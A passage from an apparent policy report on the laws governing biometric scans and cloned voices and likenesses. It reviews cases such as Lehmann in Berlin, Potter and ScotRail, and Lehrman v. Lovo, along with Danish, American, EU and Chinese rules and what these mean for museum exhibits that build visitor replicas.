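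The Act lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not name whole-body scans, and it excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight, so an exhibit that stores only body measurements is probably not covered. A full avatar probably is covered, because most body scans include the face. A venue could avoid this only by leaving the face out.

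Illinois may protect a visitor's speaker embedding more strongly than the EU does. Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data only when it is processed to uniquely identify someone, but Illinois's list of biometric identifiers, which includes voiceprints, has no such condition. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court required only that the data be capable of identifying someone. Many speaker embeddings can identify the speaker, so a court could well treat one as a voiceprint even if an exhibit uses it only to make an avatar talk.

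### What recurs in the decisions

The organisations in these cases all scanned people to recognise them, admit them or prevent them from registering twice, and none of the cases concerned a replica. The rulings on identification therefore apply directly only to exhibits that recognise their visitors. The rulings on consent, DPIAs and deletion apply more widely, because those duties apply whether or not the organisation wants to identify people.

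Regulators and courts acted without requiring proof of harm. Aena received a fine even though it denied any leak, Alexander Rosenbach did not have to show an injury, and the AEPD warned Tools for Humanity before its new site opened. The failings usually predated the first scan, because the organisation had not prepared a document properly or had not asked for consent.

One speaker's complaint was enough to lead to GSMA's fine, and one mother's lawsuit established the rule in Illinois. In Kenya, the organisations that won the deletion order were not among those scanned. The judge let them sue because only people whose data the companies held could use the regulator's complaints procedure. In a country with similar rules, a campaign group could sue an exhibition even if every visitor was happy.

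## Rulings and new laws on cloned voices and likenesses

In those cases, regulators and judges examined how an organisation had collected people's data. An actor who hears a copy of his voice advertising a shop has a different complaint, because he wants a say in how the copy is used. There may be no recording to delete, since a clone can be made from a clip on the internet.

Most people who have sued over voice clones earn a living from their voices. They claim both that they never consented to a copy and that a company used their recordings for a purpose other than the one they had agreed to. A visitor to a scanning booth could make either claim, and one can succeed when the other fails.

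### Bruce Willis's German voice

The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis's films into German. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos that mocked the German government and ended by directing viewers to an online shop. Lehmann sued for €2,000 a video, which he said was his usual fee.

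The YouTuber argued that he had picked a heroic-sounding voice suggested by the software, not Lehmann's. He also argued that paying for the voice gave him the right to use it, that listeners would think of the film star rather than the dubbing actor, and that the videos were satire.

On 20 August 2025 the Berlin regional court ruled for Lehmann (LG Berlin II, 2025). Germany has no statute on voices, but its courts treat a person's voice as part of the general right of personality. The judges treated imitation by software the same as imitation by a human impressionist, and a Hamburg court had protected a dead comedian's voice against an impressionist in 1989. The Berlin court found it sufficient that a considerable part of the audience would think Lehmann had narrated the videos, and some viewers had named him in the comments.

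Lehmann's claim was only about consent, since he had given the software company nothing. But the judges' answer to the "bought voice" defence also concerns what a voice may be used for. They found the YouTuber's payment irrelevant because nobody had shown that Lehmann let the supplier make the voice and pass it on to others for advertising. A museum that rents a stock voice for its avatars is in the same position, and should ask the supplier whose voice it is and what that person agreed to.

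The court accepted that the videos contained satire. However, they made fun of the government, not of Lehmann, and used his voice to attract viewers and customers. The missing AI label also counted against the YouTuber, as did the risk that people would think Lehmann shared his politics.

The court based damages on the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed, and a witness who books Lehmann's work put the minimum at about €1,800 for a limited use. There is no such market for the voice of Marta, the visitor in the invented example. Under the same right, she could demand that a company stop using her voice, but a lost licence fee would probably come to very little. She might do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

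### The announcer on Scottish trains

In May 2025 the train operator ScotRail replaced some of its recorded announcements with "Iona", a synthetic voice from the Swedish company ReadSpeaker. The voiceover artist Gayanne Potter was surprised to hear what she called a "dreadful" robotic version of herself, according to the BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*. She had made recordings for ReadSpeaker in 2021.

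Potter says she could not have consented to AI that did not yet exist in its current form. LBC's *Leading voiceover artist violated by ScotRail AI announcements using her voice* reports that she did sign standard terms giving ReadSpeaker the rights to the recordings. She says she believed the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software, not for general sale.

Potter's claim about purpose is more convincing than the claim that she could not have agreed to later technology. She apparently knew she was recording for text-to-speech software, and many old contracts would fail if nobody could agree to later improvements in a technology. She has some written evidence for the claim about purpose. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that Sky News saw correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to reassure her agents that it "would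 never sell them" to anybody else. The company maintains that a "very clear contract" lets it use synthesised voices for businesses. It could also argue that "them" meant the recordings, and that it sold ScotRail a voice computed from them. Consent forms should therefore mention the model as well as the recording.

No court has ruled on Potter's case. Jennifer Cass, a partner at the law firm Dentons, said in a press story copied in the AI Incident Database that the UK has no protection for image and voice. That is slightly overstated, because celebrities have won British cases over false endorsements, but it is nearly true for people who aren't famous. Potter also contacted the UK's data protection regulator, which told her the case was outside its jurisdiction, according to Evotek. The Swedish regulator seems a better place to complain, since ReadSpeaker is Swedish.

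Public pressure achieved more than the law did. After the matter reached ministers and the Scottish Parliament, ScotRail had eight employees record samples and chose Vannessa Sloan, who works in customer information, to replace Potter's voice. Russell reports in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* that Sloan then recorded hundreds of words, sentences and station names over 18 studio sessions. But ReadSpeaker's website still offered Iona, the synthetic version of Potter's voice, for sale when the new voice began in December 2025. Using an employee's voice is a good model for a museum that wants a synthetic guide, provided the employee can refuse and the agreement covers what happens if she leaves.

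### Lehrman v. Lovo

The American case involves the clearest promises about how recordings would be used. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who found work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to their complaint, an anonymous user hired Lehrman in 2020 to make recordings for "research purposes only". He asked for a guarantee that nobody would use them for anything else, and received one. Another user told Sage that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage $400.

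The actors allege that both users worked for Lovo, a cloning service that Consumer Reports tested, and that one was its co-founder. They say they discovered the clones when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". The company replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had withdrawn both voices, though the actors dispute that it withdrew them.

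Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Oetken (2025) let part of it proceed, having to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. The consent claim survived under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which prohibit using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that New York covered digital replicas only in a newer provision on dead performers. The judge disagreed, because the older sections already protected the living and a voice clone is a recognisable representation of a person.

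The court let the claim about purpose proceed as a breach of contract. The online messages were enough to form a written agreement, even though Lovo's representatives had not used their real names. A museum that promises on a touchscreen to use a voice only in one exhibit should expect a court to take that promise seriously too, although a visitor might find it harder than a paid actor to prove that she made a contract.

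Federal law helped the actors much less. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the trademark claim failed because the voices were the product, not a sign of where it came from. Copyright protects a particular recording, not the sound of a person, so it did not cover new speech in an imitated voice. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in an investor presentation and online videos. The actors could also pursue a consumer protection claim, partly because Lovo had allegedly sold its customers commercial rights it did not have.

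The actors had not received a final ruling when Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge paused the case the next day. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). A trustee in a liquidation sells the company's assets to pay its creditors, and a voice company's main assets may be its voices. A museum's contract should therefore require the supplier to delete visitors' clones before insolvency becomes likely, for instance when each show closes.

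Other claimants have first had to find out whom to pursue. The French actor Denis Podalydès took legal action over a YouTube channel that used a copy of his voice, and a Paris court ordered Google to identify the channel's creator, according to the OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). Pursuing the platforms that host the voice models can be faster. Twenty-five French voice actors got 47 clones removed from two American services, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026). They are still seeking damages.

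### Denmark's bill

In October 2026 Denmark's government introduced a bill against sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, which would give everybody a right that Potter lacked. The bill follows a broad political agreement of June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Somebody has turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her permission. She hopes the law can take effect at the new year and wants technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval on the day it was announced.

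The Danish bill targets sharing, so a studio that kept a clone of Marta's voice on a server would probably not break it until the studio let the public hear the voice. Until then, the GDPR would have to cover the stored file. The bill would also add a claim against strangers who post the replica after the museum has lost control of it.

### American statutes and the NO FAKES bill

State laws differ greatly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice, including simulations of it, and also applies to companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies. California has concentrated on work contracts. Since January 2025, it has refused to enforce a clause that lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, if the clause does not describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union representing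 them. New York has a similar rule. Neither rule helps people whose replicas do work they would never have done themselves, such as a member of the public whose replica works as a guide. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers the collection of voiceprints, and journalists and audiobook narrators have sued six technology companies under it over the training of voice models.

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that state laws were often too narrow to cover every use of a digital replica, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) notes. The NO FAKES bill, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2025, would create a national right over such replicas. A living person could license a replica for at most ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas after a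 complaint.

In April 2026, Sharma and colleagues listed NO FAKES among proposals that Congress had not passed. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, celebrities will probably benefit most, because people can use the right only if they find the copy, and actors have agents and fans who listen for copies.

### Labels under the AI Act

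Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake to disclose to the audience that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

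Marta's lifelike replica in a gallery needs a label that visitors notice when they first see or hear the replica, but a blocky cartoon with her haircut doesn't. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the museum must still label it but may place the label where it doesn't spoil the work. Suppliers of voice and video generators must also mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

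None of this gives Marta a veto, which has to come from the GDPR or a national right to her likeness.

### China's rules on voices

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies its rules on portraits to voices, and those rules forbid infringing someone's image by digital forgery. Under regulations in force since January 2023, services that offer to edit faces or voices must prompt their users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

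The Beijing Internet Court decided a case much like Potter's in April 2024. A voice artist surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a company that owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software firm, which made a synthetic voice that was later sold in an app. The court held that owning the recordings did not include the right to let others make an AI version of her voice, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. On this reasoning, a company that has rights in a recording still needs the speaker's agreement to clone the voice, so Potter's standard terms might not have protected ReadSpeaker in Beijing.

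### Who gets protection, and for how long

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover an ordinary visitor? | How long? | Can a licence be unlimited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German right to one's own voice | In force, through court rulings | Yes | Life, plus ten years for commercial use | No set maximum, but courts tend to read vague consent narrowly |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | In force | Yes, against advertising and trade | Life | Yes, in writing |
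| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | Yes | Life plus ten years, then for as long as heirs use it commercially | Yes |
| California, work contracts | In force | No, only people hired for their services | Depends on the contract | Not on vague terms, unless the person had a lawyer or union |
| NO FAKES | Bill | Yes | Life plus ten years, renewable up to 70 | No, ten years at most, or five for a child |
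| Denmark | Bill, with a planned start at the new year | Yes | Life plus 50 years, in the 2025 draft | The 2025 draft set no limit |
| AI Act, deepfake label | In force | Yes, but it gives no right to refuse | Whenever someone shows the deepfake | Permission does not remove the duty |
| China, Civil Code | In force | Yes | Life, after which close relatives can sue | Either side can end an open-ended licence with reasonable notice |

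In the EU, if a museum relies on a visitor's consent to run her replica, the GDPR lets her withdraw it, even if a likeness clause on the same screen grants "perpetual" rights. A visitor to a museum in Tennessee has no similar right to end a perpetual licence, although she has stronger formal rights over her voice than people in most of the United States.

### What performers have negotiated

The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won detailed terms on digital replicas in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike. Before scanning an actor, a film producer must normally give 48 hours' notice and obtain separate consent, with a reasonably specific description of how the producer will use the replica. If the replica does work that the actor would have done in person, the producer pays for the days it replaced. The union's 2025 video game agreement also lets performers suspend consent to new replica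 material during a strike.

Unions in other countries want the same. Potter's case prompted the British union Equity to say that performers "must be able to control and be compensated" for the use of their voices, according to RadioToday's *Gayanne Potter takes on AI over voice likeness rights* (2025). Her standard terms show that being a professional helps little without a collective agreement. Lehrman negotiated for himself and asked the right questions, but he still allegedly found his voice on sale.

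A visitor can't question a touchscreen and has nobody to negotiate for her, so she can only accept the form or walk away. She doesn't need all the terms that actors have won, because a replica that explains paintings doesn't take her job, and paying her would raise the same doubts about paid consent as the World project did. But she needs an exact description of the use, and a new request before any other use, at least as much as an actor does. An expiry date matters more to her because she is less likely than an actor to find out if a company breaks its promise.

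A city can negotiate on visitors' behalf in its contract for a booth, and a consumer organisation could agree a standard form with museums. The reviewers at Expo 2025 came close to this role, but they could only report whether an explanation was clear, whereas a union can reject a deal.

### Parody, art and news

Broad rights over likenesses can also restrict speech. A politician could use one to remove a comedian's imitation. Such rights could affect news programmes, which have to show some of a deepfake to expose it, and documentary makers, who sometimes recreate the voices of people who left letters but no recordings. On the Berlin court's reasoning, an impressionist's imitation can infringe the same right even without software.

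The Danish bill allows satire, parody, and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. NO FAKES exempts news, documentaries, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody. The Berlin judges also weighed freedom of expression, and noted that the YouTuber could go on mocking the government without Lehmann's voice. They did not decide whether publishing a cloned voice as art is always unlawful when it seems to be the real person speaking.

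Legal exceptions for comedy work better in court than on a platform, because a company that must remove illegal deepfakes quickly or face a penalty will often delete a video before checking whether an exception applies. The comedian then has to complain to get it back. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has objected to the NO FAKES bill partly for this reason. A penalty for false complaints and a quick way to restore videos would help, though a joke about this week's news may be out of date by the time the video is restored.

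Critics also warn that if the law treats a voice as property, employers and app makers will add a line to their forms that transfers it, and most people will sign. The ten-year limit in NO FAKES only partly solves this because a company could ask for a new signature every ten years. China's rule, which lets a person end an open-ended licence, suits visitors better because it doesn't depend on what they understood when they signed.

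Neither objection is a strong argument against asking museum visitors for permission. Marta is not a politician, and a venue that shows her replica to strangers isn't parodying her or reporting on her. A law could give people broad freedom to imitate public figures and still require a venue to ask a private person before displaying her replica.
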